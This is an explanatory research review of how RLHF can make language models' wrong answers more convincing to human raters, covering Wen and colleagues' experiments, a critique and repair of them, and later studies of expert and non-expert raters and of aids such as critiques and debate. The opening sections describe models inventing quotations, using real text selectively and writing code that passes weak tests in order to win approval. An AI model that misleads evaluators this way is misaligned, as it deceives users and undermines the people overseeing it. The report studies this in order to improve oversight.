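Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so the rise in approval did not reflect better answers. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance and were wrong 58.5% of the time.

The false-acceptance rates cover only questions that both the earlier and the later model got wrong. Otherwise, the later model's errors might have seemed more convincing only because they fell on questions that were harder to judge. The restriction works especially well for reading. Those questions have only two options, so both models must have picked the same wrong one, and raters saw the same false conclusion with a different argument. For programming, though, the two wrong programs can contain different bugs,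 and the later model's bug may simply be harder to find.

This restriction also makes the samples small. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of the 250 questions in equal numbers from those both models got right and those both got wrong, which leaves about 100 shared errors per comparison. If each output got one verdict, each rise in false acceptance has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. All three rises are larger than that.

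The error rate rose for most raters, so a few gullible ones did not cause the result either. It rose for 71% of readers when training used the task-specific reward model, 76% of readers when it used the general one, and 90% of programmers. The statistical evidence is weakest for code (p = 0.049), which had only ten raters.

### How wrong answers got past the raters

The model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, raters often noticed that a quotation was nonsense or supported the other option. After training, the invented evidence fitted the argument better, as with the made-up economic statistics about open-access journals.

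Sometimes the trained model used real text selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, who rule the Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. Both models wrongly chose the alien race. A rater rejected the first model's argument because its quotation didn't rule out robots. The trained model gathered passages about how the Belphins came from another solar system and ruled "by the power of love", and a rater decided it had provided the evidence needed.

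The trained model's answers also contained fewer contradictions. One question was about how hybrid open-access journals differ from fully open-access ones. The correct option was that hybrid journals keep some articles behind a paywall. The untrained model's answer was the other option, that hybrid journals use "green" practices and full ones use "gold". But the answer also described hybrid journals as a mix of the two, and a rater pointed out that a mix can't be the difference. The trained model's argument was that hybrid journals are green because they let authors pay for open access, and that full journals are gold for the same reason. Despite this flaw, the steps follow each other neatly, and a rater found the logic reasonable.

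On programming tasks, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first test. In one example, only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests, even though it passed just 26.8% of the full APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

The trained model's wrong programs also had more branches and loops, and fewer helper functions, small named pieces of code that a reader can check separately. When evaluators couldn't follow the logic, they relied on tests, which the model had learned to pass.

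Some of the changes made programs more careful. In one problem, people queue for a 25-rouble cinema ticket with notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must determine whether the clerk can always give change. The untrained model's program read the notes of the previous two people without checking that there were two. Evaluators habitually look for this kind of error, and they found it. The trained model's program included the check and, though still wrong, passed all five tests that an evaluator wrote.

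A good programmer would add that check. A milder explanation for part of the rise in false acceptance may therefore be that training removed the crude errors and left the subtle ones. That can't explain the whole rise for code, because the share of correct programs barely rose and some of the accepted programs failed more tests than the ones they replaced. But those examples are hand-picked, and the paper doesn't report how common they are.

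### Checks on effort and on the reward

In the programming task, evaluators seem to have tried harder when checking the trained model's work, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain why they accepted more errors. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Readers used the full three minutes allowed for both models, so their times provide little evidence about effort.

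In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the models again without the imitation raters, rewarding an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. People then judged answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. The false-acceptance rate increased much less than it had with the imitation raters.

The control shows that the training code could improve a model when the reward was right. It also suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing. But in the reading task, weak arguments alone could have kept false acceptance low. The reward covered only the choice of option, so training did not encourage good arguments, and many raters found them unconvincing and marked "unsure", which counts as rejection. The programming task gives stronger evidence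 that an accurate reward helps, because raters became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

The researchers also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had identified the sleeper agent's faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. On the RLHF-trained model, the best probe did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned to write bad code in response to a trigger, which may leave a recognisable trace, while a model that gets a problem wrong may have no internal sign of the error.

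### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published the critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and in the blog track of ICLR 2026. They had planned to build on the experiment, using feedback from AI instead of people. When they ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model, they reproduced the reported pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

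A model that always answers B will be right about half the time without reading anything if the correct options are evenly split. Chandna and colleagues looked for the reason in the code and found two faults.

First, the code cut every story to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. When asked to compare the full and shortened stories, GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it had answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories. A model trained on these fragments would usually have to guess the answer, and would have to invent any quotation from later in the story.

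Second, neither reward model received the story, only the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument. Each could therefore recognise an argument that sounded right but couldn't check its quotations. Judges in the earlier study that supplied the task-specific data often couldn't read the story either, but they had help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

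Chandna and colleagues say the paper doesn't mention these restrictions, which is nearly right. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's input without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the input of the model being trained, which did see the opening. Readers therefore couldn't have worked out from the table what either model saw.

Because of these two faults, the experiment can't show whether a model would improve its answers or its arguments if either could raise its score. The model had little chance to earn reward by being right, and the reward model couldn't detect when it was. Improving the argument was almost the only way left to raise the score.

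In the control, rewarding correct choices did raise accuracy on the reading task, which complicates this account slightly. If the control used the same shortened stories, the model must have found some useful clues in the opening or in the answer options. In that case, the absence of the story from the reward model's input would be the more serious of the two faults.

The faults in the programming task were milder. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions to 384 tokens and limited programs to the same length, which could have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on this task but would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect there.

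### Repairing the reading experiment

To see what the faults had contributed, Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model. The average story exceeds Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model had to reason before choosing an option, whereas the original had chosen first and justified the choice afterwards. The new prompts also described a system that marked whether each quotation exactly matched the story.

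With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose too. A further experiment removed the full stories but kept the new model and prompts, to find out how much of the improvement came from the stories.

| Run | Model and prompts | Access to the story | Accuracy after training | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, rerun | Old | Opening for the model, nothing for the reward model | About 50% or slightly less | Yes |
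| Repaired | New | Full story for both | 72% | No |
| Story removed again | New | Opening for the model, nothing for the reward model | Near chance | No |

Access to the story made a large difference to accuracy, as the last two rows show. Honest improvement was possible because the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it.

The last row also conflicts with the critique. Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that the two faults were entirely responsible for the reward hacking, but restoring both didn't bring it back. The newer model or the new prompts must have mattered too. They didn't test these separately, but they argue that the original result is fragile either way, since changing the model or modestly changing the prompts was enough to remove the hacking.

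The marked quotations may be part of the reason, because invented evidence was one of the main ways the original model persuaded people. If the marks stayed in place in the last run, the reward model could penalise an invented quotation without seeing the story. That would be a useful safeguard, but many training set-ups have no such check, and a result obtained with it doesn't show that the model wouldn't invent quotations without it.

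Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking as present when the reward rose and accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues had claimed instead that people approved more often while correctness stayed about the same. A model with flat accuracy and increasingly persuasive arguments would fit that claim but not the critique's definition. Only human raters could show whether the model in the last row was like this, and Chandna and colleagues did not recruit any.

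The repaired run produced a model that was right 72% of the time, but it also leaves open whether the remaining errors are more convincing than those the model made before training. Chandna and colleagues didn't repair or rerun the task-specific version, although its reward model was also missing the story. Each run took about three days on eight expensive processors, and they could afford only one run at a time. Their evidence therefore comes from a small number of runs in one of the three settings.

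### The original researchers' reply

Wen's team answered the critique in a section that Chandna and colleagues published with the December 2025 version. The team said that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because the experiment used a "model organism", a model that researchers give a known weakness to study its effects. They had not told the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception directly, so in their view the behaviour was still unintended.

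They defended the missing story as a way to imitate hurried raters, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They also said that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software. The largest companies may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but many others do not.

This argument is partly persuasive, because raters often have to judge claims they can't check, and a missing story is an extreme version of that. But the raters in the experiment did have the story, and before training they rejected between 53% and 59% of the wrong answers to the reading questions. Even in three minutes, a rater can search the story for a suspicious quotation, which a reward model without the story can't do.

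Time pressure on raters also doesn't explain why the model that wrote the answers saw only the opening of each text. Truncation may be common, but it matters mainly for long documents, and a short question to a chatbot fits within a limit of 482 tokens. The result may therefore apply to companies that train models to answer questions about texts the models can't fully see, but it is weaker evidence about training in which the model has the information it needs.

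The reply also describes a different kind of study than the paper did. The paper presented the training as "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with experiments that used brittle rewards. A model organism trained with a reward model that has no access to the evidence is closer to those experiments than the paper suggested, even if nobody meant it to mislead. The original team accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about what counts as intentional.

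### Which claims survive

The finding that people accepted more of the wrong answers still largely holds. Wen and colleagues measured it directly with paid, screened raters who didn't know which model they were judging, and the critique doesn't dispute the human data. Faults in the training explain why the model wrote those answers, but don't make them any less convincing to readers. The finding is strongest on the reading task, where the false conclusion stayed the same and only the argument changed.

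It also fits the results of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, the experiment that paid people for each correct judgment. A much larger share of the answers people accepted were wrong with one type of explanation than with the others. The share was smallest when people saw both an answer's merits and its weaknesses. So the supporting argument alone can affect whether people accept an error.

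The claim that ordinary RLHF causes this is much less certain. In the reading task, the training left the model little to learn except persuasion. The programming task suffered less from truncation, but its reward was a rule the researchers wrote to imitate their evaluators. The rule rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and evaluators who relied on a few easy tests then accepted more wrong programs. This is good evidence about models trained to satisfy a weak check, but weaker evidence about reward models trained on thousands of real preferences, or about developers who also run the full set of tests.

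Chandna and colleagues accept the theoretical argument that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people. They say this has already happened with feedback from users, which they distinguish from the judgments of hired raters. Liang and colleagues provide some support. Besides testing for false claims about products, as described earlier, they tested models on political questions and found that vague, evasive wording increased by about 9.8% after RLHF and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. These figures measure changes in the answers, as classified by a language model, not how many false answers people would have accepted.

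As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the human study with either the original or the repaired training. The most useful next step would be to show raters wrong answers from the model before and after the repaired training and count how many they accept. If the false-acceptance rate still rose, ordinary RLHF would be a much more likely cause.

The size of the effect is the least secure claim. The increases of 18 to 24 points come from experiments with two small models, two tasks and strict time limits, and Chandna and colleagues expect that faults in the experiments inflated them. As in the best-of-eight example, the number of errors that users believe also depends on accuracy. In the original reading experiment with the general reward model, accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would have risen from roughly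 22% to 35%. If the repaired model's errors had become convincing to the same degree, that share would have fallen from about 24% to 20%, because accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

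## How much does domain expertise protect a rater?

The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment judged passages that were new to them. Someone who already knew the subject might have recognised more of the invented evidence. But "expert" can refer to four different advantages, and when studies compare experts with crowd workers, the two groups often differ in several of them at once.

Suppose a model recommends ten times the correct dose of a medicine for a child. A pharmacist might know from training that the number is far too high. A rater who habitually recalculates every dose from the patient's weight could also catch the error. More time would help, as would a reference book that lists the dose. A careful crowd worker with half an hour and that book might find the error, while a pharmacist with 20 seconds might miss it. Separating expertise from these other factors matters to developers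 because they can give any rater more time or better sources but can't quickly give them a pharmacist's training.

### Summaries and stories

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010), Mechanical Turk workers judged machine-written summaries in a way that mirrored the expert evaluation at the Text Analysis Conference, but their ratings did not reproduce the experts' ranking of the systems. Judging a summary takes less outside knowledge than judging medical advice, because the original documents contain the facts, so skill or effort may explain much of the difference.

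Crowd workers may still judge some qualities well. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, describes research in which crowd workers struggled to judge whether a summary was useful or repetitive. In the same research, they were suitable for judging other qualities, as long as researchers interpreted the results carefully.

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had crowd workers and three English teachers score the same stories from 1 to 5 in the same interface. Each of 200 writing prompts from Reddit had one story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, both cut to at most 150 words. The raters did not know that a machine had written any of the stories.

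| Raters | Coherence, human story | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to prompt, human story | Relevance to prompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from three groups of workers on three days. On one of those days, workers rated the human stories and GPT-2's stories as almost equally relevant, although GPT-2's often drifted from the prompt within a few sentences. The teachers' relevance ratings for the two sets differed by 1.28 points.

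Many workers probably hadn't read closely, since a rater doesn't need literary training to notice that a story has nothing to do with its prompt. On average, 42% of ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, and one worker's median was 13 seconds. The teachers averaged 70 seconds for human stories and 87 for GPT-2's. The workers' average times were even longer, but these are unreliable because some workers accepted several tasks, waited, and submitted them all in quick succession.

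The teachers also had more practice. They said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, and each rated 400, while most crowd workers rated one or two. When workers saw a human story next to GPT-2's, the gap in their relevance ratings rose to 0.79 points, more than half the gap in the teachers' ratings. This gave the workers no new expertise, so part of the teachers' advantage seems to have come from having a good basis for comparison.

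The teachers read all the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, which might have affected their scores. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) removed this problem by giving three other teachers a random mixture of 200 human and 200 GPT-2 stories. They too preferred the human ones, except on grammar, where their preference was unclear.

A good record on a crowdsourcing site does not replace such training. Karpinska and colleagues accepted only workers with an approval rate above 90% and at least 1,000 approved tasks. A stricter filter removed very few additional fast workers. Clients seldom reject work, so an estimated 95% of workers have an approval rate of at least 98%. Wu and Aji required more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate of at least 99%, yet their crowd workers penalised major factual errors much less than people with master's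 degrees did.

Teachers were also not much more expensive. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $187.50 from teachers and $144 from the crowd.

### Translations

Translation depends more on specialised knowledge, because a perfect German sentence can still misrepresent the English original. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), Google researchers had crowd workers and professional translators score the same news translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Both groups could see the source text and the rest of the document. Some translations came from machines and others from people, including linguists who had reworded an existing translation as much as they could.

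| English-to-German translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-rated human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Reworded human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Highest-rated machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-rated machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

Crowd workers and professionals nearly agreed about the best human translation, but the crowd scored the machine translations more than a point higher than the professionals did. If crowd workers had simply been more generous, they should have raised the human scores by a similar amount. The crowd gave one rating for each segment of text and the professionals gave three, which makes the crowd's averages less precise but doesn't explain why they were too high mainly for the machine translations.

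For Chinese-to-English translations, the crowd ranked one machine above both human translators, while the professionals ranked both humans above every machine. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easy to compare with the source. This preference could also explain why the crowd ranked the reworded German translation below the best machine, although the professionals rated it higher than every machine.

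The researchers used a different group of professionals as the standard, who marked up to five errors in each segment. Most major errors carried a five-point penalty and most minor ones a one-point penalty. The resulting ranking of the systems largely matched the ranking from the first group of professionals' 0-to-6 scores. This standard may favour the first group, since both groups had similar training and might share blind spots.

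Even professionals often disagreed with this standard about single segments. Kendall's tau between their scores and the standard was about 0.5, so, ignoring ties, the two methods put about 75% of pairs of segments in the same order. Professional scores can therefore show which system is better over many segments while often being wrong about which of two particular translations is better. A preference label depends on this second kind of judgment.

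The crowd raters may have lacked knowledge of translation, skill at comparing texts, or both. The two groups judged the same segments with the same sources, but the experiment didn't equalise the time they spent.

Earlier research supported using crowd workers to evaluate translations, but it tested weaker translation systems. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warns that those findings may not apply to better systems. As machines stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining mistakes are more likely to require an expert to spot them.

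### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

Knowledge can also help a rater ignore impressive material that adds nothing. Weisberg and colleagues tested this in 2008 with descriptions and explanations of psychological findings. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, the good explanations gave a reason for the finding and the bad ones only restated it. Each kind appeared with and without superfluous neuroscience. An invented bad explanation would be that people forget names because names are hard to remember. The version with neuroscience would add that brain scans show activity in memory areas.

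Irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to students, but not to experts. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes related experiments by Weisberg and others. In one, people again gave higher ratings to explanations with neuroscience, especially bad ones, while experts thought the neuroscience made even good explanations worse. In another, people who compared a good explanation with a bad one usually chose the good one, unless only the bad one mentioned the brain. The added neuroscience didn't need to contain technical terms to have this effect.

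Anyone who reads the explanation about names carefully could notice that it is circular. An expert also knows that activity in memory areas is unsurprising and explains nothing about names. But experts may also have more practice judging explanations, so these experiments don't show whether their knowledge or that skill protected them.

The same thing could happen with model answers, which often include technical detail. But these texts were only a few sentences long, and the experts knew the field the extra material came from. A neuroscientist might be less resistant to irrelevant detail from economics.

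### Physics students and their teachers

In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023), 97 students, most of them in their first semester, rated answers to three physics questions. Each question came with three flawed answers from ChatGPT and a correct one written by the researchers, all four labelled as ChatGPT's. Before seeing the answers, students estimated how many points out of six they would earn on the question in an exam.

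The first question asked whether a solid or a hollow cylinder rolls down a slope faster, and the second was about waves. On both, students who expected to score well saw a larger difference in accuracy between the correct answer and the flawed ones. All the students rated the same answers in the same survey, so differences in time limits or access to sources probably don't explain this. Of these studies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of knowledge, although students estimated their own. Most had also seen the cylinder question and its solution a few weeks earlier, so some may have remembered the answer instead of working out what was wrong with the others.

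The third, harder question was why scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle when you stir it. Friction slows the water at the bottom of the glass, which creates a second current that runs inwards along the bottom and carries the scraps with it. One of ChatGPT's answers was that stirring lifts the scraps, which then sink because they are heavier than water and come to rest in the middle "due to the natural balancing of the currents". This sounds like physics but doesn't explain why the scraps move to the middle.

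Students rated this answer nearly as accurate as the correct one. The paper's abstract describes the two answers as rated equally, but the results show a small, statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). On this question, students who expected a high score were no better than the others at telling the correct answer from the flawed ones. They may have known enough physics to feel confident, but not enough about this effect.

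Students took 14 minutes on average to complete the survey, or about a minute for each of the twelve answers, and the instructions told them to go by their first impression. Their accuracy and language ratings were correlated, with coefficients between 0.45 and 0.60. Dahlkemper and colleagues conclude that good writing made answers seem more accurate. The influence could also run the other way, since an explanation that seems right may be easier to follow.

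Physics faculty had rated the same ChatGPT answers while the researchers were preparing the survey. They saw a larger difference in accuracy between the correct and flawed answers than the students did, but only three to ten of them rated the answers to each question. One faculty member rejected the correct answer about the paper scraps, then explained that they had rushed and probably misread the question.

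### Questions that a search engine doesn't answer

GPQA, a test by Rein and colleagues, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each written by domain experts and with four options. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

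Guessing alone would give 25%. If people guess at random whenever they don't know the answer, and k is the share they know, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

On this assumption, the specialists knew 53% of the answers and the outsiders knew 12%, so the outsiders gained little from half an hour with a search engine.

GPQA's questions are deliberately hard to look up, so they are not typical of what people ask chatbots. An outsider would have a much better chance of catching a wrong date in a history answer. GPQA also tests whether people can find the right answer themselves, which may be harder than spotting an error in someone else's. Still, a rater who can't solve such a problem in half an hour has little basis for rejecting a fluent wrong solution.

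Even with the right degree, the specialists missed 35% of the questions, or 26% after excluding questions they recognised in hindsight as flawed.

### When the model knows more than the specialist

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the hardest questions. Later models have improved substantially, so a specialist may now be rating a model that would outscore them on such a test.

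An invented example shows how this affects the specialist's verdicts. A model answers 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Each rater chooses an option independently and rejects the model's answer if it differs from their own. The specialist and the outsider are as accurate as their counterparts in GPQA, with flawed questions excluded from the specialist's accuracy. Wrong choices are spread evenly over the three wrong options.

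| Rater | Rater's own accuracy | Rejected, of the model's 10 wrong answers | Rejected, of its 90 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 74% | 9.1 | 23.4 |
| Skilled outsider | 34% | 7.8 | 59.4 |
| Someone guessing at random | 25% | 7.5 | 67.5 |

The guesser's detection rate is 75%, not far below the specialist's 91%. Expertise helps mainly in the last column, because the specialist rejects far fewer correct answers. But 72% of the specialist's rejections are still mistakes, and a developer who replaced the model's answers with the specialist's would reduce accuracy from 90% to 74%. Real specialists would probably catch fewer errors than in the example, since they and the model are likely to find the same questions hard and may share a misconception.

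A specialist's disagreement alone is therefore weak evidence against such a model. A false step that the specialist can point to in the model's reasoning is much better evidence, and finding one doesn't require being able to solve every problem the model can. Specialists may also notice that a question is badly posed, as GPQA's specialists did with some of the test's questions. Many tasks, such as choosing a treatment plan or designing an experiment, don't come with a list of options that includes one correct choice, so a high test score doesn't show that the model does them well.

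### Researchers judging work on their own question

Open-ended research is one such task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. An agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a long task by itself. Each agent in the study ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

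The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, with confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults and run hundreds of experiments without human help on the engineering. A reader impressed by the amount of work might have rated the papers higher. The reviewers objected to what the experiments could prove. In one case, the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed this paper, called the reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

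These reviewers had almost every advantage an expert can have, including months of work on the same question. The study had no non-expert group, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered or whether other readers would have accepted the papers. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and have released material from the experiment for others to judge.

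The rejections are also weak evidence that the reviewers could resist being misled by good writing, because the papers were badly written. Nguyen couldn't quickly tell what mattered in one, and David Africa called the other "dense and heavily hedged". The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 4 for clarity.

Finding the main flaw may not have required specialist knowledge. An AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper made almost the same objection as Nguyen, writing that failures with "six hand-designed statistics" did not rule out an advantage. But the AI reviews mixed serious problems with many minor ones, and the agent gave them similar weight. The authors' greater advantage may have been knowing which flaw was fatal. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, but since neither paper was good, this doesn't show whether it could tell good work from bad.

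### Experts outside their subject, or in a hurry

Most expert reviewers know much less about a paper's exact question than these authors did. Kirgis and colleagues describe how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures are compatible because if each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers, and only 12 or 13 of those are the same, they disagree on roughly 25 papers.

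Peer reviewers can disagree without either being wrong, but they can also miss errors. Automated matching can assign a paper to someone who knows little about its subject, and NeurIPS doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line. In 2025, reviewers at a conference workshop scored one of three papers written by an AI system above the acceptance threshold. A reviewer with a few hours may not have been able to tell whether its findings were right, though the score doesn't show that the paper misled them.

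Expertise can be narrow even within one occupation. Some of OpenAI's code reviewers missed planted bugs because they didn't know the library involved. English teachers rating stories sometimes disagreed because one of them lacked a piece of general knowledge. When two of the teachers discussed the 60 stories they had disagreed about most, one of them rejected their own earlier rating in about a fifth of cases.

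Experts also like easy-to-read answers, as those recruited by Xu and colleagues did, so they can still prefer a clear answer overall even when it contains an error.

### The comparisons side by side

Only GPQA counted right and wrong answers. The other studies compared scores or rankings, so their results can't be averaged into a single detection rate. Where a study set no time limit, the table gives the typical time.

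| Task | Groups | Same items? | Time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Gillick and Liu) | Crowd workers and experts | Same systems | – | Crowd did not reproduce the experts' ranking |
| Short stories (Karpinska and colleagues) | Crowd workers and English teachers | Yes | No limit; teachers took 70 to 87 seconds, many workers under 40 | Gap in relevance between human and GPT-2 stories was 1.28 points for teachers and 0.02 to 0.27 for the crowd, or 0.79 side by side |
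| News translations (Freitag and colleagues) | Crowd workers and professional translators | Yes | – | Best human translation led the best machine by 1.21 points for professionals and 0.20 for the crowd (English to German) |
| Psychological explanations (Weisberg and colleagues) | Novices, students and experts | Same kinds of explanation | – | Irrelevant neuroscience improved bad explanations for novices and students, not for experts |
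| Physics answers (Dahlkemper and colleagues) | Students with more or less knowledge, and faculty | Yes | About one minute per answer for students | More knowledge went with a larger gap between correct and flawed answers on two of three questions |
| Science questions (GPQA) | Specialists and skilled outsiders with web access | Yes | Outsiders averaged over 30 minutes | 65% correct for specialists, 34% for outsiders |
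| Research papers (Kirgis and colleagues) | Authors who had studied the same questions | No second group | No fixed limit | Both papers rejected, with no non-expert verdicts for comparison |

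## What helps raters who are not experts catch errors?

Developers who rely on non-expert raters can change the rating task or give the raters help. Either is an improvement only if raters accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. Raters who are made suspicious of everything accept fewer wrong answers, but they also reject more correct ones.

A change in pay had roughly that effect in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen freelancers answered questions about short stories by choosing between two options or abstaining. They had up to five minutes per verdict and could see extracts that writers had picked to support each option. At first, the pay rewarded answering if a rater was at least 60% sure. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

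| Verdict | Worth answering at 60% sure | Worth answering at 75% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 74.8% | 63.3% |
| Wrong | 17.1% | 13.7% |
| Abstained | 8.0% | 23.0% |

Raters gave up more than three correct verdicts for every wrong one they avoided. Of the verdicts they still gave, 17.8% were wrong, compared with 18.6% before. The extra caution could be useful if an expert then judged the questions they skipped, but the raters were hardly any better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

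### Changing the task

Asking about accuracy separately from preference records what raters think is true but doesn't give them a way to check it. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, crowd workers still rated long correct answers well above short correct ones. None of these studies measured how often raters accepted wrong answers with and without a separate accuracy question.

Sachdeva and colleagues had experts mark each error in the text of an answer, so that a second person can check one claim instead of the whole answer. They also used the marks to train a model to point out where answers lacked information, and people preferred answers rewritten with its feedback 84% of the time. This shows a preference for more complete answers, but not that marking errors helps a non-expert notice a false claim.

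More time helps raters only if it lets them do something they could not do before. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 crowd workers 90 seconds to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Accuracy was almost the same in pilot rounds with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, all too short to read the whole story. Most workers in the main experiment answered before their time ran out, and workers who took longer on average were no more accurate.

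Showing raters sources made a clearer difference. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw extracts supporting each option, and some saw the story, the extracts and written arguments. Workers could click on an extract to see it in the story. They were most accurate with the extracts but no arguments, and least accurate with the story alone. However, someone who had read the whole story chose the extracts for both sides, and raters of chatbot answers can't usually count on that help.

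The workers earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for each correct verdict. Everyone had the same offer, so the experiment can't show whether paying for correct verdicts helped.

### Written critiques

A critique shows raters where to look for a problem. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries of one aspect of a story or article. Raters listed as many faults in each summary as they could, with no time limit. Some also saw up to eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

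To create known errors, the researchers asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to record what it was. Raters found 27% of these flaws without help and 45% with the critiques, a large improvement, though they still missed more than half.

The people who wrote the flawed summaries judged 73% of the criticisms raters made without help to be valid, and 71% of those made with the help of critiques. The share of invalid criticisms therefore seems to have barely changed, but assisted raters made more criticisms in total. The published averages imply about 0.39 invalid criticisms per summary with help and 0.23 without.

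Every summary in this test was flawed, so the test doesn't show how often a critique would make raters reject a good one. Raters found fault with 54% of ordinary model-written summaries when working alone and 78% with critiques. The average mark they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no gold labels, so we can't tell how much of the extra criticism they deserved. Raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted, which suggests that they relied heavily on the model's judgment.

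A critic may also detect a flaw without explaining it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognised flawed answers with how well they described the flaws to people, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two closed in larger models. A better list of problems also doesn't guarantee that raters will judge more accurately. The CriticGPT study found this when contractors had to choose the correct program from a pair.

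### Questioning an assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let raters question a chat assistant instead of giving them a finished critique. "Scalable oversight" means supervising a model that may know more than its supervisor. The researchers chose tasks that neither the raters nor the model could do reliably. Experts can do these tasks, so the researchers could check the results afterwards.

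Both tasks used multiple-choice questions with four options. One took exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects. The other took questions from QuALITY, the set of long passages that Wen and colleagues also used, with a limit of five minutes per question.

| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57% | 59% |
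| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 66% | 67% |
| Rater with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Raters using the model did better than either the raters or the model alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers. For exam questions, they found it useful to ask the model whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation each time. Inconsistent replies revealed the model's uncertainty. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the text. Both methods let raters check a claim without relying on how convincing it sounded.

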